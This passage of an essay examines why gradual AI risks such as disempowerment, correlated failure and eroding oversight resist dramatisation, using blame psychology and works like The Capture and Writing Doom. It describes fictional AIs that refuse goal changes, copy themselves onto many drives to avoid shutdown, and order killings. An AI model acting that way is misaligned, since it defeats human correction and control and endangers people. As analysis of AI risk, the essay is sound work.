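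Competitive erosion of oversight has more of a plot than it first appears to. A rivalry between two firms is a familiar kind of story, and a manager fighting to keep the safety reviewers is easy to root for. But if the manager wins, the firm loses business to its rival and the danger stays about the same. That could make a good tragedy, but it has no natural climax because the reviewers leave a few at a time. If the writer adds an accident to supply one, the audience will remember the accident rather than the gradual loss of reviewers. The writer will also be strongly tempted to make the rival wicked, which would hide that the rival is in the same position.

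Gradual disempowerment is by far the hardest to turn into a story. It involves too many decisions to show, so Abbott's limit applies in full, and the people in it have little to complain about for a long time. The benefits office at least has 2,592 wrongly refused applicants, any of whom could be the main character of a film. Suppose instead that the software had made fewer mistakes than the caseworkers. Every applicant would be better off and the libraries would still be open, but still nobody in the building could change a decision, and a writer would have to make an audience care about that fact alone.

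## Why people notice a threat sooner when someone intends it

Audiences start looking for intentions before a writer gives them any. The classic demonstration is Heider and Simmel's *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), which showed 34 undergraduates a film of about two and a half minutes and asked them to write down what happened. The film showed only a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc, all cut from cardboard, moving around a rectangle with a side that opened like a door.

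Only one of the 34 viewers described the figures as geometric shapes, and even she called the large triangle "he" in her last sentence. The other 33 described living things, mostly people, though two saw birds. Nineteen told a connected story. In a typical one, a girl arrives to meet a man and brings another man along, the two men fight, and the first chases the girl round a room until she gets away. One viewer introduced the large triangle as "hereafter known as the villain".

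Heider and Simmel told a second group of 36 to treat the shapes as people, but didn't say what sort of people. Thirty-five called the large triangle aggressive, bad-tempered, a bully or something similar, including viewers who thought the other two shapes had started the fight by teasing it. When 44 more students watched the film backwards, all but two still saw human actions, although their stories now ranged from a prison break to a couple quarrelling over their child. *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes*, a modern repeat with 32 new films and 66 viewers, found much the same.

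Heider and Simmel planned their film around a fight and a chase, though, and the new films also acted out small social plots. The experiments show that people need few cues to see a character, but they do need some. Ten years in the benefits office contain no chase or collision. Someone watching that kind of drift could see a culprit who isn't there or miss that anything is happening.

Psychologists also disagree about how automatic the habit is. *Perceptions of Intentionality for Goal-Related Action* describes two camps. One holds that people assume every action is deliberate, even one described as "She broke the vase", and have to make an effort to think otherwise. The other holds that people weigh the circumstances, such as whether a man who gave another person electric shocks was forced to do it. If the second camp is right, a film that shows the director's budget has a fair chance of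 persuading its audience that the director isn't a villain.

### Suffering in search of a culprit

To explain why the culprit matters so much, the psychologist Kurt Gray and several colleagues argue that people carry a template of wrongdoing with two roles, someone who means harm and someone who suffers. People judge an event by how well it fits the template, and if one role is empty they tend to fill it. They look for a victim when an act seems wicked but hurts nobody, and for a culprit when someone suffers and nobody caused it. If no human culprit is available, they may settle on a god. Gray and Daniel Wegner tested this in 2010 with a story about a flood that interrupts a family's picnic. Readers were most inclined to hold God responsible when the family drowned and no person had caused the flood.

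In the benefits office, the wrongly refused applicants are the sufferers, and an audience will want someone to blame. The director is the nearest person, but by year 10 the software makes the decisions, and it is hard to see a computer program as a culprit.

In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, a set of eight studies, Bigman, Wilson, Gray and colleagues compared people's outrage at discrimination by humans and by algorithms. In the second study, 770 Americans read about a technology company that hired almost no women because the first stage of screening rated them lower than men. Some read that a human resources specialist did the rating, and others that a self-learning algorithm did. On a scale from 0 to 100, outrage averaged 73 for the specialist and 61 for the algorithm. Readers also rated the algorithm as less prejudiced, at 59 against 75,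 and that difference statistically accounted for the whole gap in outrage.

The effect was modest. A first sample of 240 showed no statistically significant gap in outrage, so the researchers recruited more people, and the result was significant even after a correction for the extra test. Five repeats, on race, age and sex discrimination, found effects in the same direction. However, a conference poster by Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson (2022), *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*, reported four studies with 1,252 participants in which people thought the algorithm was more sexist than the human. So it is unsettled whether people think worse of the algorithm or the human. Both teams found that the motive people see affects how they judge the case.

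Bigman and colleagues found that people were less likely to hold a company responsible, or legally liable, when an algorithm had done the discriminating. Gray's theory might suggest the opposite, that people who could not blame the algorithm would blame the company that used it. A film-maker can give audiences something to blame by giving the machine a mind of its own, since they can hate HAL 9000 in a way that they cannot hate a screening tool.

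### The same harm with and without intent

Intention affects both how angry a harm makes people and how large they think it is. Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske asked 80 people to read about a chief executive whose bad investment cut the employees' pay. Those who read that the executive did it on purpose rated the damage 39% larger than those who read that it was a mistake, although the employees lost the same amount in both versions, according to Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment*. The effect also appeared when people estimated harm in money and when they had an incentive to be accurate, according to Ames and Fiske's summary in *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not*.

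Legal training does not seem to remove the tendency to judge intended harms as more severe than equivalent accidental ones. *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases* compared judges, attorneys and people without legal training, and found this tendency in all three groups. The gap was wider among the judges and attorneys, who rated intended harms about as severely as everyone else did but accidental harms less severely.

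In *Human and Nature-Caused Hazards*, Siegrist and Sütterlin (2014) found in four experiments that people judged the same bad outcome, such as a number of dead birds, more harshly when humans rather than nature had caused it. People also rated nuclear power worse than solar power when given identical information about risk. Siegrist and Sütterlin put this down to the feelings that each hazard already arouses.

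Nobody intends an oil spill, so this is a separate effect from the one Ames and Fiske measured. Together, the experiments suggest a rough order, with deliberate harm at the top, human accidents below it and natural disasters at the bottom. Structural AI risks belong in the middle, because people cause them without meaning to. They could slip lower if people come to see technological change as a natural force, like the weather.

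Some of this sensitivity to intention makes sense. Unlike a storm, a burglar who finds the front door locked will try a window. Anyone who intends harm can adapt and come back, so a single attack is a worse sign for the future than a single accident. But competitive pressure can also get around a safeguard, without anyone planning it. Suppose the city bans software from refusing claims. The budget is as tight as before, so next year the office may buy software that only recommends refusals, and a busy caseworker will approve them by the hundred.

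### Gilbert's four features

The best-known version of the argument came from the Harvard psychologist Daniel Gilbert. In *If only gay sex caused global warming* (*Los Angeles Times*, 2 July 2006), he asked why the American government spent billions on preventing terrorism and almost nothing on preventing global warming, which he thought more likely to wreck lower Manhattan. He answered that the human brain evolved to respond to threats with four features, and that terrorism has all of them while global warming has none. Chang labelled the features intentional, immoral, imminent and instantaneous in a 2019 radio interview with Gilbert, *Why Climate Change Threats Don't Trigger An Immediate Response From Human Brains*.

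Gilbert pointed out that Americans worried more about anthrax, which someone can spread on purpose, than about influenza. Anthrax killed almost no one in a typical year, while influenza killed 250,000 to 500,000 people. "Global warming isn't trying to kill us, and that's a shame," he wrote. People also respond to threats that seem immoral because they disgust or insult them. Every society has moral rules about food and sex, but none has moral rules about the chemistry of the atmosphere.

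The last two features both concern time. An imminent threat could cause harm soon, such as this afternoon rather than in the 2050s. An instantaneous threat arrives all at once. Gilbert's example of a gradual change is a refrigerator whose hum rises in pitch over several weeks without anyone in the house noticing. A threat can be imminent without being instantaneous, as with a slow gas leak.

The scores below reflect how each AI risk would probably look to an ordinary newspaper reader.

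| | Takeover | Gradual disempowerment | Correlated failure | Competitive erosion of oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Intentional** | Yes | No | No | No |
| **Immoral** | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
| **Imminent** | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| **Instantaneous** | Yes | No | Yes | No |

If "partly" counts as half a point, takeover scores 3.5, correlated failure 2.5, erosion of oversight 1 and gradual disempowerment 0.5. Several of these scores are debatable. Erosion gets half a point for immorality because firing safety reviewers to save money looks greedy, but it looks less greedy once readers know that the rival has already fired its own. The risks differ least on imminence. Nobody knows when a takeover might happen, and gradual disempowerment may have begun already, although its worst effects would come much later. Correlated failure gets a full point because the CrowdStrike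 outage showed that it can happen on any working day.

The three structural risks rank in the same order here as they did for ease of filming, partly because the two tests overlap. An intentional threat gives a story an opponent, and a sudden one gives it a turning point.

Gilbert's article reached people worried about AI within three days of its publication. On 5 July 2006, James Hughes posted it to a mailing list on existential risks, meaning dangers that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Tyler Emerson forwarded it the same day to SL4, a list for discussing superintelligence and other far-off technologies, under the subject line "Brains tuned to respond to specific risk signals". Emerson added no comment, so the message shows that the argument circulated but not how readers took it.

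### How far the argument holds

Gilbert's article was a newspaper essay about climate change and reported no experiment of its own. In a blog post from the same day, *It's The End Of The World As We Know It And I Feel Fine* (2006), Gilbert wrote that an editor had phoned to ask why people weren't "freaking out" about global warming, and that the answers came quickly. Gilbert's Harvard publication page, *Scientific Papers & Chapters*, lists the article under essays and book reviews.

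The essay uses four features to explain why people respond differently to terrorism and global warming, but the two threats differ in many other ways. Terrorists had killed nearly 3,000 people on live television five years before the essay. Preventing another attack did not require Americans to change how they drove or heated their homes, and no industry stood to lose its main product. To find out which differences matter, researchers have to vary one at a time. Ames and Fiske did this for intention, which makes it the best supported of the four features. But their participants read a description of the harm, so the experiments measured how bad a harm seems once someone points it out, which is a little different from whether people would have noticed it on their own.

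Some threats also alarm people even when nobody intends them. In 2020 governments closed schools and borders because of a coronavirus, though most of them did not think anyone was spreading it on purpose. That threat was imminent and fast, so those two features may be enough, and a correlated failure in hospitals would probably cause alarm even if nobody intended it. Cancer is harder for Gilbert to explain. It usually grows slowly and nobody intends it, yet few illnesses frighten people more. It frightens them because it happens to a particular person, who may die of it, and none of the four features quite covers that.

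Gilbert came close to conceding this in the interview. Chang mentioned farmers with ruined crops and people in places with worsening weather, and Gilbert replied that these were the people "now up in arms about climate change". He counted this as a success for the theory because the threat was now imminent for them. But their reaction also means that slowness and the lack of a culprit are no longer much of an obstacle once the harm affects people directly.

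Chang also brought up the activist Greta Thunberg, who had told world leaders that they were failing the young and asked, "How dare you?" Gilbert agreed that this worked. Thunberg had described the same climate problem as a wrong that one generation was doing to another. Whether a threat seems to have the four features therefore depends partly on who describes it.

*Partisan Animosity as Blame*, a review of research on blame, reports that people across cultures blame intentional wrongdoing more than accidents, but that they also blame those who could or should have foreseen a harm. The competitive erosion of oversight fits this second kind of blame fairly well. AI employees have already warned about competitive pressure in an open letter, so if an accident follows, the companies will struggle to call it unforeseeable. A writer could therefore make their executives blameworthy without making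 them malicious.

### Harms that people feel directly

Losing a job is the AI harm that most resembles the farmer's ruined crop, because the victims know what day it happened. If Gilbert is right about people who are already affected, mass job losses should provoke a reaction even though nobody intends them. It is harder to predict whom people would react against.

Di Tella and Rodrik (2020), in *Labour Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection*, provide the best test. In 2018 they showed Americans a made-up news story about a garment factory that was about to close with the loss of 900 jobs, and analysed 5,685 responses. The job losses were the same in every version that mentioned them, but each gave a different cause: automation, falling demand, bad management, a move to France, a move to Cambodia, or a move to Cambodia with a passage about child labour and unsafe conditions. A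 control group read about the factory with no mention of job losses. Respondents then chose whether the government should do nothing, give the workers financial help or restrict imports.

Reading about job losses of any kind cut support for doing nothing from 19% to 10%, so people did respond even when the harm had no villain. Support for financial help hardly moved from about 70%, while support for import restrictions rose from 9% to 20%. Stories about moving production abroad raised support for restrictions two to three times as much as stories about automation or falling demand, and changing the country from France to Cambodia added six percentage points. Only the story about bad management increased support for financial help, and Di Tella and Rodrik suspect that respondents did not want tariffs to reward the managers who had caused the trouble.

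Oddly, automation also increased demand for import restrictions, although a tariff doesn't stop a factory from buying machines. Some respondents may have looked for a foreigner to blame, as Gray's theory would predict. They may also have picked restrictions because the list contained nothing else that might keep the factory open, such as a tax on the machines. A survey about a garment factory in 2018 is only weak evidence of how people will react when an AI system does the work of accountants.

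Still, the study suggests that people who lose work to AI will want something done, and that what they want will depend on the cause they have heard about. A story about a greedy AI company and one about cheap foreign competitors would direct the same anger at different targets. Either way, the anger would be about lost income. If the government then replaced the income, many people would reasonably conclude that the problem was solved. There would be no particular day when they noticed the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

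Other AI harms are easy to feel but hard to recognise. A farmer can see that the neighbours' crops have failed too, but someone wrongly refused benefits sees only their own letter and cannot tell that such refusals have become more common. Job applicants would be in the same position if firms ranked them with similar language models, as in the simulation by Kim and colleagues. Most would probably blame their CVs for being rejected.

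## How screenwriters turn a system into a villain

A screenwriter writing about something like the benefits office knows that viewers will look for a culprit, and usually provides one. Four kinds are common: a machine with a name and a will, a wicked mogul, a conspiracy, and the system itself, represented by a character. Any of them could get the benefits-office film made.

| Villain | In the film | How the film ends | The office a year later |
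|---|---|---|---|
| **A machine with a will** | The software, now called Clara, refuses claims to hide its own mistakes | A caseworker switches it off | The city has bought a rival product |
| **A wicked mogul** | The founder of the firm that sells the software despises the poor | The police lead him away | His successor has renewed the contract |
| **A conspiracy** | The director, the contractor and two councillors share the savings | A journalist prints their emails | New officials face the same budget |
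| **The system personified** | The Budget, a thin man in a grey suit, sits in on every meeting | The caseworkers learn to see him | He is still there |

The first three films leave the audience satisfied while the wrongful refusals continue. But a villain can also help tell part of the truth, in a story that nobody would have paid for without one.

### *The Capture* and the soldiers who obeyed a computer

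*The Capture* is a BBC thriller about faked video. In the first series (2019), detective Rachel Carey discovers that the intelligence services secretly alter camera footage to manufacture evidence, in a programme they call Correction. The third series (six episodes, 8 March to 12 April 2026) added AI to the plot.

*What Do We Know About The Capture Season 4?* quotes what Ben Chanan, the show's creator, told the *Guardian*. Doctors and armies have always had to decide which of the wounded to treat first, and AI now helps with those decisions, so Chanan found it easy to imagine an army that lets AI design whole operations. He then imagined a renegade regiment that tries this and becomes "completely dependent" on the system, blindly following it as it keeps changing their objective.

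Apart from the word "renegade", this is gradual disempowerment inside one regiment. Nobody has to seize command. If the computer's plans get fewer soldiers killed than the colonel's do, a colonel who loses a soldier after overruling it has to explain why, while one who followed it can point to the statistics. After a few years, the colonel approves whatever plan the computer produces.

On screen, the idea becomes Simon, whom characters describe as someone who gives orders. The fifth episode reveals that Simon is a computer, according to Fear's *The Capture series 3 ending explained*. Simon had a leading politician, Isaac Turner, shot because of what it predicted he would do as prime minister. It also orders the deaths of the spy who ran Correction and the man blamed for the shooting in doctored footage. Vincenty's *The Capture Season 3 Ending Explained*, a guide for the show's American streaming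 service, calls Simon the "newest Big Bad".

In Chanan's premise, the soldiers obey out of dependence, so nobody has to force them. In the finished drama, many of the people who serve Simon have a more sensational reason. The assassin, Noah Pierson, tries to refuse and leave, so the regiment controls him through an implant in his chest. Two of Carey's colleagues are being blackmailed. The officers at the top are, in Pierson's words, an "AI worshipping cult". These reasons are exciting and easy to follow, but they also let viewers feel sure that the same thing could never happen to them, because they don't have an implant or belong to a cult.

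Traces of the premise survive. The officers defend Simon by saying that it weighs more risks than anyone on the ground could and removes human error. When Pierson explains why Turner had to die, it isn't clear whether Simon expected Turner to start a war with Russia or avoid one. It was whichever suited "The Complex", Pierson's term for the military and the arms industry, at the time. This is Chanan's shifting objective, but it gets only one line.

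The ending is bolder than most, because nobody switches Simon off. Carey fakes a video of her own to show the public what really happened, and the regiment's colonel later tells her that they had asked Simon what it would take to make her do it. The colonel, the police commissioner, a former home secretary and the head of the official inquiry into Correction then drink to a job well done. Carey's resistance was part of the plan, so her position resembles that of the safety manager who wins the argument but loses the market. But Carey loses because powerful men outwit her, while the manager would lose even if everyone involved were decent.

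Some of the change comes from the craft of thrillers. In Script Magazine's *Big Brother Messing With You*, Chanan recalls worrying that George Orwell had already covered surveillance. The solution was to have Big Brother interfere with people as well as watch them, and this became the show's private motto. The producer, Derek Ritchie, told Pickard (2026), in *Caught on camera*, that every episode was anchored by an action sequence or a big moment for a character, and that in none of them do "we just see how everyone's getting on", though that is what a drift story is about.

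The third series of *The Capture* is only partly a case of a story about drift becoming a thriller. Chanan's regiment was renegade from the start, and he told Telly Visions, in *'The Capture' Creator Answers Our Burning Season 3 Questions*, that part of the series was about a different question, how to build cameras that nobody can fool. The show had also been a conspiracy thriller for two series already, and a writer with the same idea but no returning audience might have made something quieter.

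### A villain nobody can beat

In Suzy Shepherd's short film *Writing Doom* (2024), the writers of a political drama meet to plan its sixth season. They learn that the network's executives want the villain to be an artificial superintelligence, meaning an AI far cleverer than people at a wide range of tasks.

The technology consultant first says that existing chatbots could put large numbers of office workers out of a job, but nobody takes this up. Then someone mentions that bad actors could use AI as a weapon, which the room finds "more promising". Within a few lines, the writers have dropped a risk that nobody in particular causes and chosen one that has a culprit.

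Superintelligence then proves unworkable as a villain. One writer thinks it would be too easy to defeat, but the newcomer, a PhD student in machine learning, says it would be impossible. They test this with a game in which one team plays humanity and the other plays the AI. Humanity asks the AI to change its goals, and it refuses. Humanity tries to change them by force, but the AI has copied itself onto a million hard drives. Humanity threatens to cut off the world's electricity, and the student asks how anyone would persuade the whole planet to do that at once, against an enemy it cannot see. The AI wouldn't have to hate people to harm them, just as people who flood a valley to build a dam don't have to hate the ants that live there.

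According to the student, the exercise is supposed to produce an enemy that the heroes can beat with some struggle, "just enough for a season". The need for a beatable enemy is a separate problem from the lack of intention. A takeover has nearly all of Gilbert's alarming features, but an honest portrayal makes a poor plot because only one side's choices matter. So film-makers weaken the machine. HAL 9000 can run a spaceship and read lips, yet an astronaut disables it by hand. Fiction that favours takeover over slow decline may also portray takeover inaccurately.

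The producers phone the writers and tell them to drop the "super" and write a normal AI story. The writers decide to set the season in the present, with heroes who try to stop an AI arms race, and they discuss research, governance and international cooperation. The film ends there, before they face the harder problem of giving the heroes an opponent. In an arms race, competition erodes oversight, so the opponent would be a set of incentives. One of the writers would soon suggest making a ruthless chief executive the villain instead.

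Shepherd made the film to introduce a broad audience to AI risk. It won the $20,000 grand prize in a contest with more than 180 entries, according to *Superintelligence Imagined* (2024), the contest page of the organiser, the Future of Life Institute. The film is a well-informed joke about writers' rooms, so it illustrates the pressure on writers but doesn't measure it. Another winner, Karl von Wendt's *The Great Plan*, came closer to Chanan's premise. In it, a president announces a plan to an ecstatic audience, and the people who have to carry it out are not allowed to ask what all the new data centres are for. One judge liked how it showed people blindly following an AI because it promises good results.

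A machine with a name need not be a villain. In Shepherd's later short, *Seat at the Table*, a girl visits her father's AI company and imagines its flagship system as a polite, precocious child. Shepherd wrote that AI stories, including *Writing Doom*, tend to be so gloomy that they discourage people, and that the next project would try "making prevention sexy". But the danger in *Seat at the Table* is still a single, identifiable system in one place. The same is true of *AI 2027*, a scenario that researchers intended to be realistic, in which the dangerous system is called Agent-4.

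### A season of moguls

According to *Silicon Valley's horror shows* (Pandey, 2026), tech billionaires were Hollywood's "hottest villain" in the autumn of 2026. *Tech CEOs* (Siegler, 2026) counts four films due at around the same time. Aaron Sorkin, who wrote *The Social Network* sixteen years earlier, returns to Mark Zuckerberg and Facebook as writer and director of *The Social Reckoning*. *You Can See Everything* is about Elizabeth Holmes, who committed fraud at the blood-testing company Theranos, and *Musk* is a documentary about Elon Musk. *Artificial*, due at Christmas, is about OpenAI and is the only one of the four that deals mainly with AI. *Hollywood turns on big tech* (Sottile, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had seen the trailer and told CNBC that "it looks like an awful movie".

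Siegler doubts that the timing is a coincidence, given how hostile the public has become to the industry, but also recalls that Hollywood released two volcano films in 1997. If the hostility came first, the studios are offering a villain that viewers already blamed.

Making a mogul the villain is partly accurate, because a few dozen people decide how much the leading AI companies spend on safety and when they release a new model. A film about those people shows who holds that power, but it tends to hide how much would change if someone else had the job.

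On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, and within five days Altman was back. A writer could tell this as the story of one man's charm or ambition and the colleagues he won or lost, or as a story about incentives. Employees were expecting to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, Microsoft had billions at stake, and the directors had the legal power to remove the chief executive but couldn't keep him out. The story about incentives would still work with a different chief executive. Siegler expects *Artificial* to deal with personal and philosophical turmoil inside OpenAI, which sounds more like the first story, though a good film could tell both.

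Courtroom drama may be better at turning a system into a villain. CBS's *Cupertino*, which began on 8 October 2026, was created by Robert and Michelle King, who also created *The Good Wife*. Nemetz (2026), in *Cupertino Review*, describes it as an underdog story in which scrappy lawyers take on Big Tech. Its cases are drawn from the news, according to The A.V. Club's *Cupertino's objections to AI will not be overruled*. Rowles (2026), in *'Cupertino' Is a David vs. Goliath Story, and David Ellison Is Goliath*, compares Ellison, who heads the company that owns CBS, to Goliath.

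A lawsuit needs someone who was harmed, someone to blame and a chain of events connecting them, so a screenwriter who builds a story around one doesn't have to invent a culprit. But the defendant can be a company or a city, and to win a negligence case, a lawyer has to prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, not that anyone was wicked. The minutes of the benefits office's twelve decisions would make a decent hour of television, with one baffled official after another testifying.

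A courtroom story needs a plaintiff, which limits the risks it can cover. A wrongly refused applicant can sue, but someone who got the right decision from an office where no human could have changed it has lost nothing that a court would compensate. So patients could sue over a correlated failure, and accident victims could sue a firm that cut its reviewers, but hardly anyone could sue over gradual disempowerment.

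### The conspiracy as a crude map

The critic Fredric Jameson would probably have seen more in *The Capture* than in the mogul films. His essay "Cognitive Mapping" (1988) drew on the urban planner Kevin Lynch, who had studied how well people could picture their own cities. Bostonians managed fairly well, but residents of Jersey City, which has few landmarks, could not picture large parts of theirs. Jameson thought most people have the same trouble picturing the world economy. His example was London under the British Empire, where daily life depended on India and Jamaica in ways nobody could have worked out by looking around the city.

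People want some picture of the system they live in, and a conspiracy is the easiest one to draw. Jameson called conspiracy "the poor person's cognitive mapping in the postmodern age". He thought the picture was degraded, but it does at least attempt to show the whole system. Unlike a film about one bad man, a conspiracy film shows that the ministry, the army, the press and the courts are connected.

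In *The Geopolitical Aesthetic* (1992), Jameson read the American thrillers of the 1970s this way. In *The Parallax View* (1974), for example, a reporter investigates a corporation that recruits assassins. The corporation frames him for a murder, he dies, and an official commission finds that he acted alone. Half a century later, a framed man in *The Capture* meets much the same fate, but the false evidence is doctored video rather than a planted rifle.

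A conspiracy thriller's map of AI risks gets the connections right but the reasons for them wrong. The hundred hospitals that share a triage tool are linked, and a film that made viewers notice the link would teach them something important. But the link exists because each hospital bought the best tool, not because anyone planned it. Little of this is secret, either. The AI employees' open letter described the competitive pressure in public. A conspiracy thriller would end with that letter, because exposure defeats conspirators, but the companies went on competing after it was published.

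### Giving the system a face

Some writers personify a system without pretending that it is a person. In John Steinbeck's *The Grapes of Wrath* (1939), landowners' agents come to evict tenant farmers in Oklahoma. Some of the agents are kind and hate the work. They explain that a bank is more than the people in it: "It's the monster. Men made it, but they can't control it."

In Steinbeck's *The Grapes of Wrath*, a tenant threatens to shoot the tractor driver who has come to knock down his house. The driver points out that the bank would send another driver. The tenant asks who gave the orders, and the driver says they came from the bank, whose directors get theirs from the East. "Maybe there's nobody to shoot," the driver says. Like the viewers of Heider and Simmel's triangles, the tenant looks for a culprit, but Steinbeck makes drama out of his failure to find one, in a couple of pages and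 without a conspiracy.

The blogger Scott Alexander did something similar for a whole class of problems in the essay "Meditations on Moloch" (2014). Alexander took the name from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, in which Moloch, an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, stands for everything cruel in modern society.

One of Alexander's examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms, each earning $1,000 a month. Each farm's waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so the waste from all thousand wipes out their profits. A filter stops a farm's waste and costs $300 a month to run. If everyone installs one, everyone earns $700. Then a farmer called Steve switches his off. One farm's waste now reaches the lake, so Steve makes $999 and the others make $699. They notice, and start switching off their filters too. Once 400 filters are off, Steve earns $600, less than when everyone cooperated,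 and the farmers who kept their filters on earn $300. Any one of them would still gain $299 by switching off.

Alexander describes fish farmers who are killing a lake that none of them wants dead, and he calls the culprit Moloch. He didn't mean that a demon was at work. He wrote that talking about the system as an agent "throws into relief the degree to which the system isn't an agent". A reader who looks behind the name for someone who wants this result finds only the fish farmers.

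Personifying the system itself, as Moloch does, keeps more of the mechanism than any of the other villains. It works better on the page than on screen, where an actor would have to play Moloch and the audience would expect someone to defeat him. Medieval playwrights could give Death and Goods speaking parts, but a character called the Budget would seem very odd in a modern drama about housing benefit.

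The name Moloch can also mislead the person using it. Alexander argues that only another god, by which he means a superintelligence that shares human values, could defeat Moloch, mainly because governments have bad incentives of their own. But the farmers could also appoint an inspector to fine anyone whose filter is off, and $300 a month would be enough. Describing the problem as a god makes it easier to overlook an ordinary remedy like this.

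### Who is to blame when nobody meant it

Steve did switch off his filter, though, and he knew what it was for. An obvious objection to the idea of harm without a villain is that real companies and officials make these choices, and they would like everyone to believe that "the system did it."

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, shows how strong this objection can be. A computer took people's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. For example, if a student earned A$26,000 in half a year of work and then claimed benefits for half a year without any, the computer recorded A$1,000 for every fortnight. The student then appeared to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits, and the government asked for money back. It claimed about A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts from more than 400,000 people.

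From outside, Robodebt looked much like the benefits office, with software meant to save money and nobody in particular at fault. But a royal commission found in 2023 that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income this way didn't fit the law, and that the proposal went to the cabinet without the warning. A film that blamed nobody for Robodebt would be false, and it would help several people avoid blame.

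A writer has to find out whether a drift story is true before telling it. If people knew about the harm and hid it, they belong in the story as culprits. Being caught in a prisoner's dilemma is a better excuse, but a firm that cannot afford to keep its reviewers while its rival drops them can still ask for a law that requires both to keep them. If it lobbies against that law, competition no longer excuses it.

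That still leaves cases like the benefits office, where everyone signed honestly and wrongful refusals rose anyway. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article on public officials. When many people contribute to a decision, it is hard to say, even in principle, who is morally responsible for the result. Blaming whoever is at the top may punish someone who knew little, and blaming the whole organisation can amount to blaming nobody. Thompson preferred to ask whether each person's actions or omissions helped to cause the harm, and whether that person acted in ignorance or because someone forced them to.

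Each director in the benefits office might reply that one signature made very little difference. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit responds to that argument by imagining a thousand torturers who each press a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to feel. Every torturer can truthfully say that no victim noticed the difference. Parfit's answer is that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, even if it does no noticeable harm alone.

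In J. B. Priestley's play *An Inspector Calls* (1945), a police inspector questions a prosperous family at dinner about a young woman's suicide. The father had sacked her for leading a strike, and the daughter had got her dismissed from a shop. The daughter's fiancé had taken her as a mistress and left her. The son had made her pregnant, and the mother had persuaded a charity to turn her away. Nobody planned her death, and none of them knew what the others had done. Priestley gives each of them a share of the blame and one evening to accept or refuse it. The play has been staged regularly since.

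The family's faults are easier to dramatise than the directors' because each family member was unkind to somebody in person, while the directors were only thrifty. But one of Thompson's questions suggests a scene that would suit the directors. Noise hid the trend in the weekly figures but not in the yearly ones. By the end of year 5, six steps had raised wrongful refusals from 1,440 a year to 2,016, and chance moves a yearly total of that size by only about 40. Anyone who had rechecked a decent sample of refusals would have seen the rise. So at some point in those years, a busy director who meant no harm must have looked at a proposal to recheck last year's refusals, seen what it would cost, and put it off until the spring.

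## Fiction that shows gradual decline without a villain

Writers were telling stories about machines, gradual decline and unintended harm before computers existed. E. M. Forster published one, "The Machine Stops", in 1909. So the claim that fiction rarely shows AI risks without a culprit needs checking, starting with whether such stories are rare.

### What people have counted

In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 works, some of them non-fiction, and found four hopes, each paired with a fear. People hope AI will let them live much longer, but fear losing their identity in the process (inhumanity). They hope to be free of work, but fear becoming redundant (obsolescence). They hope machines will fulfil their desires, but fear that people will then have no use for one another (alienation). They hope for power over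 others, but fear that AI will turn on them (uprising), which is the only one of the four fears that needs a hostile machine.

Slow loss is an old theme, but a list of recurring fears doesn't show how often each one occurs. A story about slow loss can still have a villain, such as a greedy boss who is entirely to blame for workers being made redundant.

Films about AI contain a lot of fighting. *The Fictional Archetypes of AI* (Peiro, Loup and Aroles, 2025) used software to sort the text of 113 AI film synopses into six groups, based on which words tend to occur together. The largest group, which the researchers named "antagonist", had 27% of the sorted text and featured words such as "fire", "shoot" and "gun". The smallest, "institution", had 8%, with words such as "government" and "system". Even that group includes *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), in which a defence computer takes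 over the world. These percentages are shares of text, though, and fights take more words to describe than meetings do.

Fiction also tends to give its AI a mind. Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022), in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, worked with Japanese critics and a novelist to choose and score 115 fictional AIs. The 25 that were infrastructure, such as networks that run buildings, averaged 0.81 out of 1 for consciousness, almost as high as the 0.85 of the human-like robots. Few of the 115 consisted of many simpler parts working together, and Osawa and colleagues remark that people find such an intelligence hard to imagine. The experts chose for variety, so their list does not show what is typical.

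For *SciFi-Benchmark*, the largest collection, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) had a language model recall 824 works in which a robot or an AI makes an ethical or unethical decision. A story of gradual decline, in which no single decision matters much, would be unlikely to meet that criterion. Each example question in the paper puts one machine, such as Skynet or HAL 9000, in a difficult situation and ends with "What do I do?"

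For Sci-fi Interfaces' *Untold AI* (2018), the designer Christopher Noessel compared nearly 120 films and series with the recommendations in several manifestos about AI to find what the fiction left out. Twenty-two recommendations matched a lesson that audiences might take from the screen, and 27 matched none. The missing ones included managing labour markets that AI upends, letting people request human review of AI decisions they object to, and finding measures that show when AI is heading somewhere dangerous. Noessel suspected that monitoring is hard to film because the writer has to explain both the AI and the monitor.

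Nobody seems to have counted how many AI stories show serious harm that no character intended. A count would need a fair sample of novels, films and series, and several readers who agree on what caused the harm in each. The readers could decide mostly by asking whether the harm would still happen if the worst character were gone. Until someone does this, the claim that such stories are rare is an impression, with some support for films and very little for novels. But we can still look at how the known exceptions work and apply the same test to them.

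### Starting after the decline

Fiction can portray a slow decline by skipping most of it. E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909) opens when people already live alone in identical underground rooms, where buttons bring them food, music, medical care and the faces of their friends. The reader mostly follows Vashti, who gives ten-minute lectures on the history of music from her armchair and is content. She is shocked that her son Kuno wants to see the surface of the Earth.

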